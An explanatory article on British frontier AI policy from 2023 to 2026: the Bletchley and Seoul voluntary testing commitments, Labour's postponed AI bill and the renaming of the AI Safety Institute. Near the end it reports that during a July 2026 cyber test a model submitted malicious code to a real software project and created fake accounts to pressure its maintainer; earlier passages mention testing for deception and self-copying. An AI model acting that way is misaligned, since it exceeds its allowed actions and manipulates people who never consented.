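# The United Kingdom's promised frontier AI bill and the renaming of its AI Safety Institute

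## The voluntary arrangement Labour inherited, 2023 to mid-2024

The United Kingdom has no law requiring the companies that build the most capable AI models to let an outside body test them before release. The Labour Party promised binding rules for these companies before it won the general election of July 2024, but in government it postponed the bill several times, and there was still no Act in early December 2026. Britain instead has promises from the companies and a government body, the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), which tests models when their developers agree. Both took shape under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government between the summer of 2023 and the spring of 2024.

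### Frontier AI and the making of a law

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 would not count today. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, where older systems did one job each. Very few companies can afford to build a frontier model. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) is the transcript of a hearing with Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had just represented Sunak in preparing an international summit on AI safety. Clifford told the MPs of a rumour that OpenAI had spent about $60 million training GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and said the models of 2024 would take 10 to 100 times as much. Neither the government nor the developers,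 he added, could say in advance what those models would be able to do. This uncertainty is the main argument for outside testing.

A party that wants to put a duty on such companies usually starts with its manifesto, the programme it publishes before an election, which carries political weight but isn't legally binding. If the party wins, its ministers write the King's Speech, which lists the laws they intend to pass and which the monarch reads out at the opening of each parliamentary session. On a technical subject, the responsible department often holds a consultation so that companies and critics can object before ministers settle the bill's text. The House of Commons and the House of Lords then each debate the bill's principle, go through it clause by clause and vote on amendments. Once both have agreed on the text, royal assent makes it an Act. Parliament often gives ministers the power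 to fill in the detail of an Act later through secondary legislation, which MPs and peers can normally accept or reject but not amend. An Act on frontier AI might, for example, create the duty to submit a model for testing but let ministers decide how powerful a model must be before the duty applies.

A government can let a promise lapse at any of these stages, but most easily at the King's Speech. If ministers name a bill there, everyone can ask at the end of the session what became of it. If they say only that they mean to legislate, there is no title, text or date, so nothing visibly fails when the session closes. Ministers can also bring in a bill the speech never listed, since by custom it includes a line about "other measures". But a listed bill gets priority, which matters because parliamentary time is scarce and departments compete for it. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of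 British AI regulation, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) observe that in Labour's first King's Speech, in July 2024, the government said it would "establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models but did not fully commit itself to a bill in that session.

### Sunak's two positions

Sunak's government had set out its approach to AI in March 2023 in a white paper, a document that lays out policy ministers may later turn into law. It chose to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Existing regulators would apply common principles in their own fields. The Information Commissioner, for instance, would apply them to personal data, and the medicines regulator to medical software. Ministers thought it "premature" to act on the large models underneath products like ChatGPT and feared that doing so would stifle innovation.

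The same government was also becoming worried about those models. It had put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, at first largely to build British capability and encourage adoption. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Sunak then turned the taskforce towards safety and put Ian Hogarth in charge, a technology entrepreneur who had written in favour of slowing the race to build more general AI. In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that nobody had explained what the three companies would share.

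In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, Sunak said that the only people testing frontier models were the people building them, and that Britain should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". But he also said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate". Asked why, he said that Britain had historically done well by encouraging innovation and that it was "hard to regulate something if you don't fully understand it", according to the City A.M. article *Rishi Sunak*. These positions were compatible only if the government could come to understand the models without a law giving it access to them. A week later Sunak had an arrangement meant to make this possible.

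### What the companies agreed at Bletchley Park

The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which set out the risks of frontier AI and the need to work on them together. The declaration created no legal obligations.

The testing agreement came from a smaller meeting on the second day, attended by ten countries, the European Union and nine companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google (with Google DeepMind), Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China did not attend. Clifford told the MPs that its absence had always been planned, because Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets and the tests touched on national security.

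Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the Commons that the summit had secured "Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models" and called this a "game changer" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). Clifford said the nine companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them.

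The published text contains much less than that. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what the meeting agreed, records that participants recognise the importance of collaborating on tests and accept that new models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment. No company undertakes to give a particular model to a particular body, and the text sets no minimum testing period and no consequence if a test finds something dangerous. Governments accept a growing role in seeing that models "developed within their countries" are externally evaluated. Eight of the nine companies were American and the ninth, Mistral AI, was French, though Google's DeepMind worked from London. On the most natural reading, the US government therefore had the first claim on most frontier models.

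A week later ministers gave Parliament a firmer account. In a written statement of 9 November, which Parallel Parliament (2023) reproduces, they welcomed commitments from the companies "to work with the institute to allow for pre-deployment testing". The companies may well have given such assurances in private. Clifford said that detailed access agreements with three of them were still being negotiated, and were very complex because of the commercial and security secrets involved. When Dawn Butler, a Labour member of the committee, pressed him on how firm the promise of access was, he replied, "It is not a law", and said that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered into it in good faith.

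### An institute without powers

On the second day of the summit the government also turned Hogarth's taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The Institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), gave it three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to research ways to make them safer, and to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The Institute was part of the department (DSIT), which was responsible for AI policy until the government abolished DSIT in 2026. Ministers promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year to the end of the decade, provided the Institute could show that it still needed the money.

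The evaluations were to cover four kinds of risk. Testers would measure how much a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. They would look for harm to society, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. They would attack the model's safeguards to see how easily they break. They would also look for abilities that could lead to loss of control, where a system acts outside human oversight and its operators cannot reliably stop it. DSIT gave the examples of a system deceiving its operators and copying itself.

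It made sense to do this testing inside government, because a company cannot properly test whether its model helps with a weapons programme when the knowledge needed to judge the answers is secret. The testers would get the model in the same form as the public. Clifford said that the government had not asked for the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and that the agreements let the testers work without the company logging their questions.

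Once it had results, the Institute could share them with the developer, suggest fixes, advise ministers and publish. The industry body techUK (2024) told its members that the Institute would publish only selected portions of its findings, keep its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and withhold anything proprietary or sensitive.

The Institute had no statutory powers, so it could not demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. DSIT said openly that the Institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". A company could refuse access without breaking the law, and could claim to have kept its promise even if it handed over its model only the evening before launch.

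The design still had advantages. Companies were more likely to show an unreleased model to researchers than to an inspector, and the Institute could hire quickly and start testing while a bill would still have been going through Parliament. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that he would have expected such a government body to go "extraordinarily wrong" but had found one that moved as fast as a technology start-up. Ritchie and colleagues quote him as evidence that the Institute quickly impressed the industry. But companies might not keep giving access when a launch date was close, as Clifford recognised. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival. Clifford told the committee that once it had close competitors, the commercial pressure to release early would be very large.

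### The case for binding rules, and the conditions attached

The Commons committee had already recommended a narrowly focused AI bill, but the King's Speech of 7 November 2023, the last before the election, did not include one. At the committee's hearing the next day, Emran Mian, the DSIT official responsible for digital technologies, said the government had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, replied that Parliament could not now legislate until 2025, and that it would be remarkable if no regulator's powers needed adjusting for AI.

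Mian's answer was adequate, if limited, for data protection, competition and medicines, which had regulators. Developers of frontier models had no regulator of their own, and when asked about them he pointed to the testing that the new Institute would do. The policy for frontier AI was therefore the voluntary arrangement, which had no basis in law.

Three months later ministers conceded that this would not be enough indefinitely. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, they kept the sector-by-sector approach for most AI but argued that it suited highly capable general-purpose systems poorly. A flaw in one model can cause harm in many sectors at once, and no single regulator's remit covers the whole model. The law also tends to hold the wrong party liable. In a hypothetical case in the response, an accountancy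 firm buys a recruitment tool that discriminates against applicants because the foreign-built model underneath learned from biased hiring records. Liability will usually fall on the accountants, or at most on the company that sold them the tool. Neither is well placed to fix the model. The developer is, but it has the least clear legal duties of anyone in the chain.

Ministers also acknowledged that companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems, that commercial incentives might not match the public good, and that the voluntary approach would become much harder to run if more companies reached the frontier. They expected that every country would "in time" want mandatory rules for such systems, and they outlined how Britain's might work. The rules would apply only to the small number of developers above a threshold. Ministers would set this threshold by combining the computing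 power used in training with performance on tests of risky capabilities, and would adjust it as the technology changed. Duties might include disclosing information about training data, managing risks and meeting standards of corporate governance.

Then came the conditions. The government would consider legislating only if:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- it had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
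- it was not sufficiently confident that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- it was confident that binding rules would reduce risk significantly "without unduly dampening innovation and competition".

Together these conditions were demanding, and nearly all of them depended on how confident ministers felt. No set date or event would trigger a bill. A government that did not want to legislate could have responded to almost any evidence by saying that its understanding of the risk had not yet matured, while one that did want to could have declared the conditions met within a month. The only firm deadline was for a further paper, an update on new duties for developers, which ministers promised by the end of 2024.

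### Which companies gave access

Outsiders could at least try to check one of those conditions, whether all the companies were keeping their voluntary promises. In late April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind had given the Institute access to a model before release, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The AI Safety Newsletter noted in its summary of the report that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the Institute any access beforehand. Clark, who had praised the Institute's speed, commented that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who then ran global affairs at Meta, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American safety institute.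 His position is consistent with the text of the Bletchley statement but hard to reconcile with what Donelan told the Commons.

Politico's report deserves some caution because it relied partly on unnamed people close to the matter, and neither the companies nor the Institute published a list to check it against. It also describes only the spring of 2024. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that it had given the Institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and by December the British and American institutes had published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded version of that model and of OpenAI's o1. In October 2025 a minister said the Institute had tested over 30 models since its founding, in an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), though that figure includes tests done after release as well as before. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the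 public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, the Institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Access therefore improved a great deal without any change in the law, but the companies still decided whether to grant it, and it was in dispute again by September 2026.

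Britain and South Korea held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, a few weeks after the Politico report. On 21 May, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China and one developer from the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to write and follow its own framework for keeping the risks of its models to a tolerable level, with accountable management and some public transparency. The UK government announced that, in the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". On paper this goes further than Bletchley because it includes a promise to stop, but each company judges, under the framework it wrote, whether it has mitigated the risk. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chaired the summits' scientific report, welcomed the commitments and told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously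 have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether voluntary promises were enough, given the trouble over access, and when it would push for mandatory ones. According to the magazine's article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

The Commons committee was less satisfied. In its final report, on 28 May, it said it was "concerned" by suggestions that the Institute could not access unreleased models, which if true "would undermine the delivery of the institute's mission". It asked the government to name the models the Institute had tested before release and, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, to say whether the Institute had asked any developer for changes. Sunak had called the general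 election six days earlier, so the committee's questions, and the paper on binding duties due by the end of the year, passed to the next government.

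## Labour's pledge and the short bill it promised, November 2023 to December 2024

On 2 November 2023, the day Sunak announced the voluntary testing agreement at Bletchley Park, Labour's shadow technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised that the party would introduce binding rules instead. Kyle became technology secretary when Labour won the election in July 2024. He described the planned law several times between November 2023 and December 2024, and the duties it would impose became lighter, mostly while Labour was still in opposition.

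### How the pledge narrowed

Under Labour's original pledge, companies would have to report to the government before training a model above a certain capability threshold, and their safety tests would need independent oversight, as Lloyd reported in *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023). They would also have to meet tough information security standards, according to the Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* (2023). Kyle said a Labour government would act "urgently", because unchecked models could spread misinformation, undermine elections and help terrorists build weapons.

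The duty to report before training was the most ambitious of these. It would have given the government months to prepare its tests or ask about safeguards before the model existed, but it would have been hard to write into law. Clifford told MPs a week later that even developers could not say in advance what their next models would be able to do. A capability threshold would therefore have needed a proxy that companies could measure before training, such as planned computing power, and Labour did not propose one.

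Dawood noted later that month, in *Will Labour grasp the opportunities of new technology?*, that Labour had not said whether it would create a regulator to enforce the rules or give new powers to an existing one. Lucy Powell, who had held the digital brief before Kyle, had suggested licensing AI like medicines or nuclear power, which would require companies to get permission before operating. Kyle proposed that companies report and test, without needing permission to operate.

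In February 2024 Kyle told the BBC that Labour would "move from a voluntary code to a statutory code", under which companies would have to "release all of the test data" and say what they were testing for. Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data* still listed independent oversight and the duty to report before training among Labour's plans, and described them as going "significantly further" than the Bletchley agreement. But "statutory code" could also describe a narrower law that only made the companies' existing promises enforceable.

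By the summer Kyle was describing the smaller version. On 12 June, three weeks before the election, he told technology executives and investors at London Tech Week that Labour would require frontier developers to release their safety data, to "legislate the standards that are already in the voluntary code". He said he did not want to disrupt that code, only to maintain its standards and make sure that new entrants to the market had to meet them too. He also promised to put the Institute on a statutory footing. *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* (Davies, 2024), which reported the speech, mentioned neither a duty to report before training nor independent oversight. The report may have left them out, and Krupa (2024), in *UK Labour government would legislate for AI rules, lawmaker says*, had the impression that Labour would "boost" the rules as well as put them into law. But Kyle's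 later statements as a minister all follow the June version.

The Labour Party's manifesto, *Change* (2024), appeared the same month. It devotes half a sentence to frontier AI, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The other half promises a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The sentence comes under the heading "Driving innovation", directly after a plan for an office that would help regulators approve new technologies faster. It specifies who the rules would cover and that they would be binding, but not what they would require, so a minister could have kept the promise with either the tough regime of November 2023 or the light one of June 2024.

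### A King's Speech without a bill

Labour took office on 5 July 2024, and the press expected an AI bill in the King's Speech twelve days later. In the official text, *The King's Speech 2024* (Prime Minister's Office, 2024), most promises of legislation end with the title of a bill in square brackets. A promise to ban exploitative work practices, for example, ends with "[Employment Rights Bill]". In the next sentence, the government promises only that it "will seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, and no bill title follows. "Seek to establish" is also weaker than the manifesto's "introducing".

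Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) counted more than 35 new bills in the programme and noted that on AI the government had "stopped short of proposing any specific laws". In *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, the lawyers Deniston, Edwards and Bond pointed out that the briefing notes accompanying the speech did not clarify the government's plans for AI. The lawyers could only guess that the "requirements" might resemble what Kyle had promised in February.

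A bill may well have existed in some form. Nover wrote in *From Sunak to Starmer* that ministers had pulled it from the speech at the last minute without saying why. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* also reported persistent rumours that the Conservative government had been working on AI legislation, which was widely expected to make the developers' voluntary commitments mandatory. If the rumours were right, Kyle inherited work on a bill much like the one he later described.

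Kyle gave the first official outline on 26 July, in a written statement to Parliament. The statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), was mainly about a plan for economic growth through AI that he had asked Clifford to write. It also repeated the manifesto commitment on legislation and added that the Institute would get a statutory footing and a permanent remit. Kyle called the proposals "highly targeted". They would create no new rules for people who use AI, and would focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today", which suggests that models already on the market would be exempt. He argued that a law would help growth by ending developers' uncertainty about future regulation, and said he would "shortly" launch a consultation.

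Four days later the House of Lords questioned his junior minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, and peers wanted an AI law to cover many other things (Hansard, 2024). Lord Knight asked about deepfakes in elections, Lord Clement-Jones about police use of facial recognition, Lord Evans about official decisions made with AI, and Lord Holmes about musicians and writers whose work AI companies had used without paying. Jones held to "highly targeted legislation" on the safety of the most powerful models, but she told Holmes that the consultation on it would also look at the balance between innovation and protection for creators. In September Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, went further and hinted at Labour's conference that legislation would clarify the use of copyrighted material, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). Within ten weeks, two ministers had linked the supposedly narrow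 bill to copyright, one of the most contested questions in AI policy.

Kyle and Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, discussed the bill with Google, Microsoft and Apple at a meeting at the end of July, according to Iptegrity's *Whatever happened to the AI Bill?*, which cites the Financial Times. The government then planned to have the bill ready by the end of 2024.

### What the short bill would have done

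Ministers never published the short bill, so this account relies on their descriptions of it. The fullest are Kyle's remarks at a Financial Times conference on 6 November 2024 and his evidence to the Commons technology committee on 3 December. Both times he said the bill would make the companies' existing testing agreements legally binding and turn the Institute into an arm's-length body, one that the government funds but ministers do not run day to day.

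At the conference Kyle called the voluntary arrangement "a good code" and said it was "working", according to the newspaper's report, as extracted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. He said legislation would come in the next year. In the extract, he also promises to present it "in the current parliament", which could run until 2029, while Tech Monitor wrote "the current parliamentary session", a much tighter deadline.

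In December Kyle sought to reassure the industry that the law would impose no new requirements. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he was not changing the code, "merely putting it on to a statutory footing", and twice promised not to disrupt the level of regulation that it had established (*Oral evidence*, 2024). Hersey (2024) concluded in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* that developers would not face stricter rules.

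According to a footnote to the transcript, Kyle later asked the committee to read "the voluntary code" as "the voluntary commitments agreed at the AI Safety Summits". These were the loose Bletchley statement and the Seoul commitments, not a single code that could be put into law. To make the Bletchley promise binding, ministers would have had to decide which models it covered, how long before launch the Institute must receive them and what kind of access it would get. Almost any answer would have been stricter than the voluntary arrangement. The Seoul commitments would have been easier to copy into law, but a company's duty to follow its own framework would have been only as strict as that framework. The sensible reading of Kyle's assurance is that the law would require companies to do what the best of them already did voluntarily.

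The change to the Institute was clearer. In late 2024 it was a directorate of DSIT, and a minister can redirect, rename or close a directorate without asking Parliament. Kyle told the committee that he wanted a body with long-term objectives "set in statute" that would stay out of the "rough and tumble of politics", and that no minister, "including me", could play games with. The government had wavered on this in October, when Clark said only that the law would "strengthen the role" of the Institute, in a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Hersey (2024), in *UK consultation on AI legislation will kick off 'shortly,' minister says*, took this as a retreat from putting the Institute in statute, but three weeks later Kyle restored the promise.

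Independence from ministers would not in itself have given the Institute power over companies, and it isn't clear that the Institute would have gained any. In its reply to the Commons committee's report of May 2024, the government said that a statutory footing was meant to strengthen the Institute's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. "Voluntary" is an odd word to use if the Institute was about to receive a legal right to test models. Perhaps the duty to cooperate would have fallen on the companies, and someone other than the Institute would have enforced it.

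Kyle also gave the Institute a narrower job than the summit had. After Bletchley, the Conservative government told Parliament that frontier models would undergo safety tests before and after release. When Allison Gardner, a Labour member of the committee, asked Kyle who would monitor models once they were in use, he answered that the Institute needed to focus "entirely" on the period before deployment and that existing regulators would take over afterwards. Yet ministers had accepted in February 2024 that no existing regulator's remit covers a general-purpose model as a whole, so a dangerous ability discovered after release might have been nobody's responsibility.

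Ministers also never said how powerful a model had to be before the law applied, what the penalty for refusing a test would be, who would impose it, or whether anyone could stop a release. Kyle's assurances are some evidence that nobody could have stopped a release, since the voluntary arrangement contained no such power and he had promised not to go beyond it.

The choice of threshold alone could have greatly changed which models the bill covered. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper on the planned bill from the former prime minister's think tank, compares three thresholds adopted or proposed elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act used 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, an American executive order used 10²⁶, and a Californian bill used a training cost of $100 million. The European threshold would have covered a model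 trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but the American one would not.

### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a company that had signed up at both Bletchley and Seoul finishes training a new model in January 2025 and wants to launch it in March. The model is well above any likely threshold. In reality, only the voluntary commitments applied then, because even a bill that reached Parliament in late 2024 would hardly have become law in time. The table shows the other two regimes as if they were already in force.

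| | Voluntary commitments | Labour's February 2024 promise | The short bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | It owes the Institute nothing | It tells the government that it plans a model above the threshold | No duty that ministers mentioned |
| Before launch | It gives the Institute access if it chooses to, on terms the two negotiate | It runs safety tests under independent oversight and hands over all the test data | It must give the Institute access, on terms supposedly no stricter than the voluntary ones |
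| If it refuses | It breaks a promise but no law | It breaks the law; penalty never stated | It breaks the law; penalty never stated |
| If tests find a serious danger | It decides what to do, having promised at Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks it cannot sufficiently reduce | No power to block the launch announced | No power to block the launch announced |

The February promise would have affected the company earliest, probably some time in 2024, when it was still planning the model. It concerned information more than access. Kyle spoke of companies handing over their data so that the Institute could reassure the public that somebody independent was looking, and he did not say that the Institute would run the tests itself. The short bill would have affected the company only once the model existed, but it would have given the government's own testers access to it. Computing's *IT Essentials*,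 a 2025 opinion column, describes the bill as a duty on companies to share their frontier models with the Institute.

If the testers found in February that the model gave real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, they could tell the company and ministers under all three regimes. As far as anyone outside government knows, the company could still launch in March under any of them. The law would have ensured that the government found out, and a company that launched anyway would have known that ministers had the results. This could count for a lot in practice, but it falls well short of what a medicines regulator can do. At the December hearing, Kyle complained that online companies could release products without proving them safe, unlike the makers of the bottles and pens on the committee's table. Nothing he said about the short bill indicated that it would put that burden on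 the makers of frontier AI.

It was hard to establish exactly what the companies had promised. Hansard (2025) records that in July 2025 Viscount Colville of Culross, an independent peer, told the Lords that Google's launch of Gemini 2.5 that March contrasted with a promise he said Google and others had made at Bletchley, to accompany every new frontier model with a "safety card" that described the tests and named the testers. The published Bletchley statement contains no such undertaking, though the Seoul commitments do ask for some public transparency. A law that merely enshrined the commitments would have brought such disagreements into the courts, unless its drafters first settled what the companies had promised.

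### Whether to legislate then

Kyle's main argument in February 2024 was that governments had taken far too long to respond to social media and should get "ahead of the curve" with AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI, had similarly told Dawood that a technology is much harder to regulate once an economy depends on it, and that without a law developers have too little incentive to build in safety. By December Kyle had added that he did not think anyone could go on television and justify leaving such a powerful technology to a voluntary code among the companies.

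He had weakened his case for a law by insisting that the code worked. At the December hearing he named no company that had broken its commitments, and he praised those that had given the Institute access. If the companies were complying and the law would require nothing more of them, a sceptic could fairly ask why it was needed. The best answer is the one he gave at London Tech Week, that a law also binds companies that haven't signed anything yet. It would also bind a signatory that later wanted to back out under commercial pressure.

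Opponents worried mainly about investment. Tim Wright, a technology lawyer at the firm Fladgate, told Computing that Labour's plans were "laudable at first blush" but needed a lot more work to avoid discouraging investment and innovation. In the July debate the Conservative peer Viscount Camrose pointed to the "enormous difference" between AI investment in Britain and in the European Union with its AI Act, and to Meta's decision to pause some AI training in Europe because of the rules. The investment gap is weak evidence that regulation deters investment, because the Act came into force two days after he spoke. Meta's pause is better evidence, but it concerns a broad law, and Jones replied that Britain intended something much narrower.

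The Tony Blair Institute published the most detailed analysis in September 2024. The paper's authors came from the think tank, Oxford and Cambridge, and one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had advised the technology secretary. Jack Clark of Anthropic and policy executives from Microsoft and Meta contributed, without necessarily endorsing every point, so the paper is also a fair guide to what the companies could accept.

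The paper supports a narrow bill in principle, because experience in other industries suggests that companies often ignore voluntary codes when nobody monitors or enforces them. According to the paper, the risks from current models were limited, but nobody knew what the next ones could do, and the government lacked the tools to find out. The paper also supports making the Institute independent. An earlier government had meant the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to become independent, but it never did, which the paper argues made it less effective.

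On the central measure, however, the paper disagreed with Kyle's method. It advised the government not to write the existing commitments into an Act, because not all of them translate easily into legal duties and because the science of testing was too young. It recommended that Parliament set the aims and leave thresholds, access and test methods to expert bodies, which could revise them. Such an Act would last longer than one with fixed numbers. But Parliament would pass it before anyone knew how demanding it was, and a later minister could make it stricter or let it fall into disuse. Kyle's promise of no new burdens would have been hard to keep under such an Act.

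The paper acknowledged that enforcement was the weakest part of any British scheme. Fines do little to change the behaviour of very large companies. Most frontier AI comes from abroad, so keeping a model out of Britain alone would do little for safety and might reduce investment in the country. The paper listed other ways to enforce the rules, such as excluding a company from government contracts or from national resources like UK Biobank, a large store of health data. It suggested that ministers might hold the power to impose penalties until Parliament decided on a regulator. It said the Institute should report on compliance but never enforce it, since companies might stop confiding in a body that could punish them. The limited effect of a British ban is a strong argument against a power to block releases, but a weaker one against a duty to submit models for testing, because a developer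 that learns of a flaw from British testers can fix it for customers everywhere.

The authors repeatedly advised against rushing the bill, but had only a short delay in mind. They thought the ideal moment to introduce it might be early 2025, around the AI summit in Paris that February. By then ministers would know who had won the American election and could still influence the European code of practice for general-purpose models, due in April.

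## The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute, February 2025

By early 2025 ministers were talking about AI mainly as a source of economic growth. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Clifford had written at Kyle's request, came out on 13 January. Most of its recommendations concerned computing power, data, skills and the wider use of AI, and the government agreed to take all 50 forward. On 10 and 11 February France hosted the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates that he had not come "to talk about AI safety" but to talk about "AI opportunity" (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). Britain and the United States then refused to sign the closing declaration. The Americans said they wanted to avoid excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text lacked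 "practical clarity" on global governance and had not addressed "harder questions" about security, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

### The announcement in Munich

Three days later, on 14 February, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of ministers, diplomats and military leaders, that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the new name matched "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing". He said its staff were scientists, not politicians, and were studying whether AI could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and "how AI could undermine human control". He added that they were not looking into freedom of speech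 or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

Kyle also said the Institute had found that in 2024 AI models performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and that it had got past the safeguards of every model it tested. However, he assured companies that the testing was "not a barrier to market access". His assurance was compatible with the short bill he had described, but he did not mention the bill.

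The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, set out the organisational changes. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. The Institute would assess frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and draw on expertise from the National Cyber Security Centre. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In Munich, Kyle added that he had told the Institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and that it would share the results with allies but not with the public. He presumably had Chinese models in mind, since early in the speech he had mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model had surprised the industry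 a few weeks before.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had already included safety, security and models that anyone can download in the Institute's scope in its 2023 founding document. The Institute remained part of DSIT, with Hogarth as its chair, and gained no power to demand models from companies. In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, called the Institute "highly effective" but still dependent on the companies' goodwill.

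Kyle explained the decision again on 24 February, in a written statement to Parliament and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee. Neither document mentions the short bill or the statutory footing that Kyle had promised the committee in December. The press reported on the same day that ministers had postponed the bill.

### What the four documents promised

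| | On bias and freedom of speech | On loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, 14 February | The Institute "will not focus" on them | No mention |
| Munich speech, 14 February | Its scientists "are not looking into" free speech or deciding what counts as bias | Losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" |
| Written statement, 24 February | Its work "doesn't centre on" them | Risks may come "from the models themselves" |
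| Letter to Onwurah, 24 February | It "will not focus" on them | Risks may come "from the models themselves" |

*AI Security Institute*, the written statement by Kyle (2025), uses "doesn't centre on", which describes what the Institute was already doing, and says the new name reflects "the priorities they have always focussed on". The letter from Kyle (2025), dated the same day, uses "will not focus", which indicates a change of remit. The press release is also inconsistent, describing a "reset" and a "revitalised" Institute while quoting Kyle's promise that the Institute's work "won't change".

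The documents also differ on loss of control. The press release lists weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, but does not mention that an AI system might act against its operators' wishes. In Munich, Kyle said that losing oversight and control of advanced AI "must be avoided at all costs". In the statement and the letter, he cited the warning in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, the scientific review chaired by Bengio, that models themselves might become a source of danger. Meyer's article in Fortune, published at 12:01 a.m. London time, before Kyle had spoken, reported that the Institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok", which was a fair inference from the press release.

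### The agreement with Anthropic

In the same press release, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic. The two would share ideas on how AI could improve public services and speed up scientific research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to exploring how the company's assistant, Claude, could help government agencies. According to Meyer, the government would also use Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses anonymised conversations with Claude to infer how people use AI at work, to help plan for changes in the workforce. Neither side mentioned money, and ministers said they would seek similar agreements with other leading companies. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* noted the lack of firm commitments and judged the deal "more of an MOU", a memorandum of understanding, which is normally not binding.

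The agreement was the work of a new Sovereign AI unit, not the Institute. The separation matters because the Institute tests Anthropic's models, and a government that hopes a company will modernise its public services has a reason not to embarrass it. The Institute has since published findings that embarrassed Anthropic. In July 2026, during one of the Institute's cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The Institute reported the incident and then published an investigation of the model's behaviour. This is only one case, but it counts against the suspicion that partnership would keep the Institute quiet.

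### Three explanations for the new name

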